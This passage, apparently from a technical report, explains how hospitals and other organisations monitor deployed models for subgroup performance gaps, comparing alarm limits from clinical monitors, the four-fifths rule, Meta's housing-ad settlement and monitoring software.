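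If a hospital uses doctors' agreement with the model in place of missing outcomes, the model can appear to improve while it is getting worse, because agreement rises in every subgroup when doctors gradually stop questioning it. The same rise could also mean that doctors had learned when to trust the model. Luis and colleagues therefore treat it as a reason to investigate, not as proof of over-reliance.

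The platform also deleted raw monitoring data after 30 days, so the team lost the second site's data before extracting it. A CUSUM on a small subgroup may take months to fire, and investigators will want to see the individual cases from before the alarm. The hospital should therefore keep the records for at least as long as its slowest chart takes to detect a fault, plus the time an investigation needs.

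### Monitors in daily use

Hospitals often start without a subgroup baseline. Epic's Deterioration Index, which predicts which inpatients will get worse, has spread to hundreds of hospitals since 2017. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* notes that Epic does not report the index's performance by race, ethnicity, age or sex. A hospital that wants to compare the index's current performance in a subgroup with its performance at release has to estimate the earlier figure from its own patients, and a short baseline period makes that estimate uncertain.

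Two published accounts describe monitors that ran alongside a live system for months or years. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors Control Tower, a model that identifies inpatients who may need palliative care. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (Shia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports on a system that assigns shifts at a hospital in Taiwan. The table compares both monitors' limits with those of the breast-screening trial and FAMOS.

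| System | Limit | Who chose it | Alarms | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening, Kelly and colleagues | model's recall rate at most 2 points above the first reader's | study team | both services over the limit | one change of cutoffs |
| FAMOS, Luis and colleagues | 5% chance of a false alarm per chart | researchers | 4 charts | not studied |
| Control Tower, Faust and colleagues | P value of 0.05 for each input, with no fixed limit for action | the model's developers | no total; 14 incidents in a sample log | repairs and messages to staff |
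| Nurse scheduling, Shia and colleagues | ratio between 0.80 and 1.20 | borrowed from the four-fifths rule | number not reported | monthly committee review; decisions not reported |

Only the nurse-scheduling system had an automatic alarm for subgroups, and its subgroups were staff with different levels of experience, not patients. Luis and colleagues cite other monitoring programmes in radiology, at the Mayo Clinic, Stanford and the diagnostics company Unilabs, which track things such as failures, drift and user feedback. The English mortality alerts give a fuller record of what happens after an alarm, though they monitor hospitals rather than models. Outside medicine, Meta monitors the delivery of its housing advertisements under a legal settlement, which the next section covers.

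#### Control Tower

Control Tower uses 126 inputs, such as laboratory results, and produces about 80,000 predictions a day. Four members of the team that built it take monthly turns monitoring it. The person on duty checks a dashboard every Monday and Thursday, which takes five to ten minutes if nothing is wrong.

The dashboard plots each input's history and colours it red if a statistical test finds a significant change since training at the 5% level. With 126 inputs, about six would turn red by chance. The dashboard applies the same test to missing values, which would add about six more. To decide which changes matter, the team looks at how much each input contributes to the model's predictions.

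Faust and colleagues chose not to set fixed limits for action. One analyst might ignore a 5% shift that another would treat as urgent, so the person on duty emails colleagues and the group decides together. The paper argues that separate limits for over a hundred inputs would be impractical and would still need human review. Deciding case by case is reasonable for inputs, most of which have little effect on anyone. It would work poorly for subgroup gaps, because a team that decides after seeing the data can always find a reason to wait. There are also far fewer gaps than inputs to set limits for.

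Their sample of errors from 2019 to 2023 has 14 entries. Thirteen are failures of databases, servers or data feeds. The other began when the clinic adopted a new laboratory code for troponin, a blood test for heart damage. The model did not recognise the code, so troponin tests seemed to become steadily rarer. The team fixed this by linking the new code to the old input. They compiled the list from their emails with the IT staff, so it may overstate the share of technical failures. The list also cannot be used to calculate a false alarm rate.

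The dashboard has no outcome data. The team had planned to collect data on which patients received palliative care but did not finish before a clinical trial of the model began, so they could infer a loss of performance only from changes in the inputs or the predicted risks. If the model had started to miss more patients in one group while its inputs looked normal, the dashboard would not have shown it.

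The most transferable part is the plan for telling clinical staff. It has four levels:

- blue: the tool is working normally;
- green: a minor change, for instance to the screen layout;
- yellow: performance may be worse, for instance because scores are a day old, so staff should use their own judgement;
- red: a serious error, such as an input that is missing entirely, so staff should stop using the tool until the team has fixed it.

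A hospital could assign subgroup alarms to the same levels. If the result for a group is "cannot tell" but the estimate is worrying, the tool might be rated yellow for that group and stay blue for everyone else.

#### CHARTwatch

CHARTwatch predicts which patients on the general medicine wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto will die or need intensive care. Its equity evaluation was a single retrospective comparison between the period when the model was live, from late 2020 to mid-2022, and an earlier period. The evaluation set no alarm limit, so it produced no alarms.

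Sensitivity was similar across groups defined by age, sex, homelessness and neighbourhood, but the model produced more false positives among the oldest patients. Some of that difference may reflect their higher risk, so an alert on the age gap in false positive rates might stay on permanently. The evaluation did not examine combinations of attributes, because too few patients had the outcome.

The biggest change after CHARTwatch launched was in code status orders, which record whether a patient wants resuscitation. The share of homeless patients with a new order rose from 2.7% to 27.5%, with no significant change among other patients. Deaths outside palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6% overall, but the change was not significant in any subgroup. Sensitivity and calibration charts would not have shown the difference in orders, because they don't measure what staff do after a flag. A hospital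 that wants to know whether a model serves its groups equally would therefore also need to track the response to flags in each group. CHARTwatch's evaluators had no data on how clinicians used the alerts, so they could not tell how much of the change was due to the model.

#### Nurse scheduling

The system that Shia and colleagues studied assigned shifts to 156 nurses. Before its introduction, the 42 nurses with less than three years' experience took 42.1% of the night shifts but made up 26.9% of the nurses, a ratio of 1.56. The system audited such ratios every quarter and sent an alert when one fell outside 0.80 to 1.20, though another part of the paper gives the upper limit as 1.25. A committee of 13, including nursing managers, an ethicist, a lawyer and an elected nurse, reviewed the alerts each month.

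The ratio's definition affects how strict the limit is. Shia and colleagues compare novices with all nurses, including the novices. Dividing night shifts per novice by night shifts per other nurse gives 1.97 instead of 1.56. On that scale, their upper limit of 1.20 would be about 1.30. An organisation that borrows a ratio limit should check that it defines the ratio the same way.

During the six months with the new system, the ratios for night, weekend, overtime and consecutive night shifts were between 1.01 and 1.04. If the hospital had assigned shifts at random, the ratio in a quarterly check of about 90 night shifts would have fallen outside the limits 25% of the time. The ratios were steady because the software balances the shifts when it builds the schedule. An alarm on something the organisation controls directly can have narrow limits and few false alarms, but the same limits would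 not suit a clinical model's sensitivity, which depends on which patients fall ill.

The counts behind these ratios need checking before anyone relies on them. Novices took exactly 69 undesirable shifts in each of the four categories before the change and 49 in each afterwards, which is very unlikely for separate counts. The earlier period also has more consecutive night shifts (190) than night shifts (164).

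### Testing an alarm on the organisation's own records

A hospital can get some idea of the faults its alarm missed by reviewing periods when it didn't fire. Suppose the hospital monitors ten subgroups monthly for two years, and four of the 240 results set off an alarm. It then picks 24 of the 236 quiet results at random, examines the missed cases in each, and finds no fault. By the usual 95% limit, up to 12% of the quiet results, or about 28, could still contain a fault. The review is worth doing for the individual patients it uncovers, but it provides little evidence of how reliable the alarm is.

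The hospital can better estimate the false alarm rate by shuffling the weeks in its past records. It takes two years of results for group B, sets the chart's expected miss rate to the average for those years, and puts the weeks in random order. Shuffling removes any trend, so every alarm in the shuffled record is false. Keeping each week intact preserves most clusters of related patients. If the hospital repeats the shuffle a thousand times and 12% of the shuffled records contain an alarm, the average time between false alarms is about 16 years.

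To measure detection, the hospital picks a random week in each shuffled record and turns a quarter of the catches after it into misses, which lowers sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.60. It then runs the chart and records whether the alarm fires and how long it takes. This test uses the hospital's own patient counts and clusters, unlike a fully synthetic one. The team can repeat it with a slow decline, like those in the veterans' data, which a chart tuned to sudden faults may take much longer to detect.

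## Numerical limits in laws, settlements and software

A hospital that sets its own alarm limits has to defend them, so it may prefer a number that someone else has published. Staff can apply a fixed public number without a statistician, everyone knows in advance what counts as a failure, and outsiders can check the result from a few counts. Such a number is also hard to bargain down, unlike the case-by-case decisions of the Control Tower team, because a result of 75% clearly falls short of a limit of 80%.

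### The four-fifths rule

The best-known limit of this kind comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US agencies adopted in 1978. For each group of applicants, the employer calculates:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

Under the four-fifths rule, the agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning the procedure disadvantages the group.

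Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply for jobs, and the employer hires 6 men and 4 women. The selection rates are 12% and 8%, so the ratio is 0.67 and the employer fails the four-fifths rule. If the employer had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the ratio would have been 1. The rates differ by 4 percentage points, with a standard error of 6 points, so these figures provide almost no evidence about how the employer treats women.

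The next table shows how often the rule would flag one of two groups by chance if the employer selected 10% of each on average.

| Applicants in each group | Chance of a ratio below 0.80 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 69% |
| 500 | 24% |
| 5,000 | 0.02% |

The rule can miss real differences in large samples. If an employer selects 50% of 5,000 men and 42% of 5,000 women, the ratio is 0.84 and the employer passes, although the difference is about eight standard errors from zero.

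The rival test is whether chance could explain the difference. In two 1977 cases, the US Supreme Court suggested that a difference of more than two or three standard deviations should arouse suspicion. The employer who hired 6 men and 4 women would pass easily, at 0.67. But this test flags trivial differences when there is enough data. With 10,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 50% and 48% are 2.8 standard errors apart, though their ratio is 0.96.

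The four-fifths rule sets a margin but no required strength of evidence, whereas the significance test requires evidence of a difference of any size. The guidelines allow for both, so a smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. Organisations that borrow the 80% figure often omit these qualifications. The interval check from the section on small subgroups also works for ratios.

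The four-fifths rule also doesn't carry over well from hiring to predictive models. In the running example, the model flags 24% of patients in group A and 17% in group B. The ratio is 0.71, so an alarm based on the rule would fire from the first day, only because the base rates differ.

Applying the ratio to error rates avoids that problem, but the rate of chance alarms then depends on whether the hospital compares sensitivities or miss rates, even with the same patients and the same 80% rule. Suppose the hospital accepts ratios between 0.80 and 1.25 and group A's sensitivity is exactly 0.80. If the hospital compares sensitivities, the alarm fires when group B's sensitivity falls below 0.64, which happens by chance in about 3% of months. If it compares miss rates, the alarm fires when group B's miss rate is below 0.16 or above 0.25, which happens by chance in about 49% of months.

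### The rule's legal standing in late 2026

The four-fifths rule is part of disparate-impact law, which can make an employer liable for a practice that disadvantages a group even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the guidelines are unconstitutional, arguing that they allow liability for unequal effects alone and so push employers to make decisions based on race. It also noted that the guidelines were still in effect. The opinion does not have the force of law, and employers can still face disparate-impact claims (Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026).

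Federal agencies have been abandoning the guidelines. The government's personnel office removed references to them from its regulations, effective 31 July (NT Lakis, *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against private employers, had already decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact (Epstein Becker Green, *The Death of Disparate Impact*). It also took down a 2023 document that encouraged employers to check AI tools for adverse impact (Seyfarth, *EEOC-Initiated Litigation*, 2026).

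The EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the commission's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and that other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines. On that schedule, the four-fifths rule remains in effect in December 2026, although the EEOC, its main federal enforcer, no longer pursues disparate impact cases.

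The Office of Legal Counsel's argument affects how an employer responds to an alarm more than the alarm itself. Its leading example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which a fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. The Supreme Court held that this was itself unlawful discrimination. In the office's view, even a neutral change to a procedure is discriminatory if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. But the office accepts statistics as one form of evidence for intentional discrimination, so its opinion gives employers no reason to stop measuring. An employer that finds a gap, traces it to a faulty input and records the repair is probably safer than one that adjusts the results until the ratio passes.

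The opinion also notes that nearly every employment practice has some adverse impact on some group. That is a good argument for a margin, whether or not one agrees with the legal conclusion.

### Meta's housing advertisements

A settlement between the US government and Meta sets more elaborate limits. Meta's algorithms may show a housing advertisement mostly to one sex or race even when the advertiser has chosen a mixed audience, which the Justice Department alleged was discriminatory. Under the settlement of June 2022, Meta agreed to build a Variance Reduction System. While a housing advertisement runs, the system keeps measuring who has seen it and tries to bring that audience closer to the audience who could have seen it. *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) is Meta's own account of the system, which went live in January 2023.

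Meta's system does this by changing bids. Each time a person opens a page with space for an advertisement, Meta holds an automatic auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. If an advertisement has reached too few women, the system can raise its bids for people whose past behaviour resembles women's. The system doesn't receive data on any individual's sex or race.

#### Variance and coverage

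The settlement's central measure is called variance, but it differs from the variance in statistics. An impression is one showing of an advertisement to one person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, set out the definition, which uses two shares for each group:

- eligible ratio: the group's share of all impressions, from any advertiser, that went to the eligible audience in the past 30 days;
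- delivery ratio: the group's share of this advertisement's impressions.

The eligible audience consists of everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting choices and has seen any advertisement on Meta in those 30 days. Then:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

The variance is roughly the share of impressions that would have to move between groups to make the delivery ratios match the eligible ratios. Meta calculates it separately for sex, with two groups, and for estimated race, with four. Suppose the eligible ratios for four groups are 56%, 19%, 13% and 12%, and the delivery ratios are 48%, 21%, 20% and 11%. The differences are 8, 2, 7 and 1 points, and the variance is half their sum, or 9%.

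The targets apply to coverage, which is the share of housing advertisements in a four-month period whose variance is no higher than a limit of 5% or 10%. An independent reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, checks whether the targets were met in each period. The table gives the final targets and the results for May to August 2024 from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

| Variance limit | Target, at least 300 impressions | Result | Target, more than 1,000 impressions | Result |
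|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met all eight targets, by between 3 and 8 percentage points.

#### How the targets allow for noise

The four-fifths rule applies the same limit whether there are 50 applicants or 5,000. Meta's targets account for chance better because they exclude advertisements with fewer than 300 impressions, and because an individual advertisement can exceed the limit without putting Meta in breach.

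Both provisions are needed. For an advertisement with exactly 300 impressions and an eligible audience that is half women, the variance would exceed 5% about 7% of the time if each impression went to a woman or a man at random. The same people often see an advertisement repeatedly. If 100 people each saw it three times, the variance would exceed 5% about 27% of the time, even with no bias in the system. A limit that every advertisement had to meet would therefore cause many false alarms, whereas the share of advertisements that meet the limit is stable when calculated over thousands of them.

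Chance adds more variance for race than for sex because there are more racial groups. With group sizes like those in Guidehouse's test data, chance alone creates an average variance of about 2.3% for sex and 3.6% for race at 300 independent impressions. This may explain part of the difference between the targets, but not most of it, because the targets for race are also much lower for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions.

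Under this design, nobody has to act on an individual failure. Up to 19% of the larger advertisements can exceed the 10% limit for race, by any amount. This may be tolerable for advertisements, which are short-lived, but a hospital that copied the design could do serious harm. If it monitored ten subgroups and required 90% of the monthly results to be within the margin, a model could fail the same subgroup every month and still comply. A hospital should instead apply a coverage target within each subgroup over time.

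#### What the reviewer checked

Guidehouse recalculated variance and coverage from figures that Meta supplied and got the same results to the first decimal place. It also created artificial users and advertisements to test the steps that come before those figures.

Meta measures the eligible audience from a daily sample of about 6,000 people for each advertisement. In the test data, these samples had the same mix of sexes and races as the full audience. Coverage at the 5% limit for sex was slightly lower in Meta's samples (78.9%) than in the full audience (79.4%), so sampling made Meta's results look a little worse than they were.

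Guidehouse treated 385 people as an adequate minimum sample because it gives a margin of error of 5 points. That margin is too wide, since it is as large as the stricter variance limit. A sample of 6,000 is much more suitable, with a margin of about 1.3 points. Samples rarely fell far short of the requested size, and Guidehouse calculated that the smallest ones could not have changed the verdict.

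Meta adds random noise to the counts by estimated race so that no one can work out a person's race. The noise pushes some advertisements over the variance limit and others under it. If more advertisements start just below the limit than just above it, more will move out of compliance than into it, and coverage will fall. Guidehouse found that pattern in the 2024 data, so the noise probably didn't help Meta in that case. Replacing negative counts with zero, which Meta also does, could help it by reducing the measured variance of advertisements with few impressions. Guidehouse accepted this as standard practice.

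Meta estimates race with BISG, whose errors an earlier section described, and uses a probability cutoff of 50%. A person with a 63% probability of being Black would be above that cutoff but below one of 70%. Guidehouse found that changing the cutoff changed both variance and coverage. It accepted 50% because other organisations and regulators use it, but their use of it doesn't show that the resulting figures are accurate.

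The calculation also excludes some impressions, such as those where Meta doesn't know the person's sex or the area has too few people for BISG. Guidehouse concluded that these omissions were too small to matter.

Imana and colleagues are less impressed by the review. Meta proposed the reviewer and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent. The reviewer sees only aggregated data, so it can confirm Meta's arithmetic but has little means of checking whether the impressions went to the people Meta reported. The tests on made-up data only partly solve this problem. Running test advertisements, as Imana and colleagues did, would be a useful addition to the review.

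#### Impressions, large advertisers and costs

Imana and colleagues first criticize the settlement for counting impressions instead of people. If an algorithm shows an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, men and women each receive half the impressions. If the eligible audience is also evenly split, the variance is zero, although 100 times as many men as women have seen the advertisement. A hospital can make the same mistake with a model such as P-WIN, which scores each child every 30 minutes. If the hospital counted scores instead of children, a few long stays could dominate a subgroup's figures.

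The second criticism is that coverage gives every advertisement equal weight, whether it has a thousand impressions or a million. Meta could meet the target for race while leaving out the largest 19% of advertisements. Imana and colleagues estimated the effect using a sample of about 33,000 political advertisements from 2024, which had 1.3 billion impressions in total. The largest 19% had 79% of the impressions. The researchers don't claim that Meta leaves out the largest advertisements, only that the settlement permits it. They recommend separate coverage targets for small and large campaigns, which would be an easy fix.

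Their third criticism is that Meta can comply by levelling down, which means showing an advertisement to fewer people in the better-served group without showing it to more people in the other. They bought advertisements to find out what happens in practice.

The researchers used six ads: one for a hair product, one for golf, two for universities, one for insurance and one for financial services. They ran the ads in pairs, with one copy labelled as housing and the other unlabelled, because the housing label turns on the Variance Reduction System. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. The researchers built the audiences from North Carolina voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white people and of women and men. They ran three pairs per ad for sex and three for race, for a total of 36 pairs.

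| Result | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Race: pairs with variance above 10% | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Race: pairs with variance below 5% | 0 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
| People reached, average change | – | down 9.8% |
| Cost per 1,000 people reached, average change | – | up 12.0% |

For sex, variance was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs without the system, so there was little left to correct.

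The reduction for race is large, but the experiment somewhat favours the system. The researchers couldn't see the eligible ratios, so they estimated them as the average delivery ratios of the advertisements that ran with the system on. If the system consistently missed its target in one direction, this method would hide the error. The figures do show that the system makes very different advertisements reach similar audiences.

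The changes in reach and cost are largely the same result, because each advertisement had a fixed budget. Reaching 9.8% fewer people for the same money raises the cost per person by about 11%. The estimate also includes the whole effect of the housing label, not all of which may be due to the Variance Reduction System. The paired advertisements went to different audiences, and competition from other advertisers may have differed between them. With 36 pairs, an average increase in cost is credible, but its exact size is uncertain.

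Levelling down also occurred in four of the six pairs for the hair product, where the system reduced the number of people reached in both groups. Variance still improved in these cases. Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler method, splitting the budget between groups, and found that it reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system. So the losses come from the way Meta chose to comply, and the settlement's measures gave it no incentive to choose differently. This is another reason to pair a limit on a gap with a minimum for each group.

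#### Beyond the settlement's reach

Meta voluntarily extended the system to employment and credit advertisements in October 2023, without the settlement's targets. Imana and colleagues tested the extension by running the hair-product advertisement three times for each label. Black users received 60–65% of its impressions with no label, 55–60% with an employment or credit label, and 43–44% with a housing label. One advertisement is weak evidence, but the results suggest the system corrects less where Meta has no binding target.

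Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, adds that the system covers only sex and race, not disability, national origin or combinations such as Black women. Ebadolahi also argues that a fairness goal should not depend on past delivery, as the eligible ratio does. If Meta has long shown fewer advertisements of all kinds to some group, that group's eligible ratio is low, and under the settlement a low share of housing advertisements counts as correct.

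The settlement scheduled court oversight to end in June 2026, four years after the judgment. Even if a settlement's limit is strict and well audited, another limit must replace it to protect people after oversight ends.

### Limits in monitoring software

Software companies have less reason than a court to set a numerical limit, and some let the customer choose it. Amazon SageMaker Clarify, a widely used tool for monitoring models, compares a measure of bias with a range that the user specifies. Amazon's documentation gives −0.1 to 0.1 as an example, but those figures aren't tied to any particular harm. A hospital that copies them accepts a 10-point margin without having decided whether it is appropriate.

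Clarify accounts for uncertainty by calculating a bootstrap confidence interval from the recent data at each check and raising an alarm only if the entire interval lies outside the allowed range. This is the optimist's rule from the section on small subgroups, since an inconclusive result counts as a pass.

That makes the alarm slow for group B. Suppose the hospital checks the sensitivity gap each month with a range of −0.1 to 0.1 and a 95% interval, and group A's sensitivity stays at 0.80. The alarm fires only if the model catches 15 or fewer of group B's 30 positives, which almost never happens while the model is working as intended. If group B's sensitivity falls to 0.60, the alarm fires in about 18% of months, so the average delay is nearly six months. The CUSUM with a limit of 5.89 detects the same drop in under two months.

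Other tools build in the four-fifths rule. Aequitas, an auditing toolkit from the University of Chicago, accepts ratios between 0.80 and 1.25 by default, and users can apply that range to error rates as well as selection rates. If applied to miss rates in a subgroup as small as group B, the default would produce false alarms in about half of all months, as calculated above. Before switching on any default, a hospital should run it on its own past records with the weeks shuffled, as described in the last section, and count the alarms.

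### Medical-device and AI law

US law requires medical device manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, but it sets no limit on how much worse a device may perform for one group of patients than for others. When a manufacturer wants advance permission to update an AI device, the FDA asks it to propose criteria for acceptable performance, so any numerical limit comes from the manufacturer and applies only to that device.

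The FDA has asked for advice on how organisations evaluate AI devices after deployment, but its contract with ECRI has not yet produced a limit that a hospital could adopt. Health Data Management reported in November that ECRI was still looking for hospitals to help build an evaluation framework and had given no timetable.

ECRI also now accepts reports about AI through its network for reporting medical device problems. These reports can quickly reveal a dramatic failure, but they are poorly suited to finding a gap between subgroups. A single missed case of pneumonia looks the same whether the model misses 20% of a group's cases or 40%. Calculating the miss rate requires the total numbers of positive cases and misses in the group, and incident reports include only some of the misses.

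Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, providers will have to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, following a written plan. Organisations that use the systems will have to monitor them according to the provider's instructions and report serious incidents. The Act sets deadlines for those reports, but it doesn't set a maximum gap between groups, a minimum sensitivity or a false-alarm rate.

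The EU AI Act requires providers to state a system's accuracy in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups. Hospitals could monitor against these figures. If a supplier states that its model has a sensitivity of 0.80 in group B, the hospital can start a CUSUM on the first day with an expected miss rate of 0.20, without waiting months to estimate a baseline. The supplier measured that sensitivity on other hospitals' patients, though, so an early alarm may mean that the figure never applied locally. Even then, the model would be performing worse for the hospital's patients than the supplier had stated, and the hospital could raise the discrepancy with the supplier.
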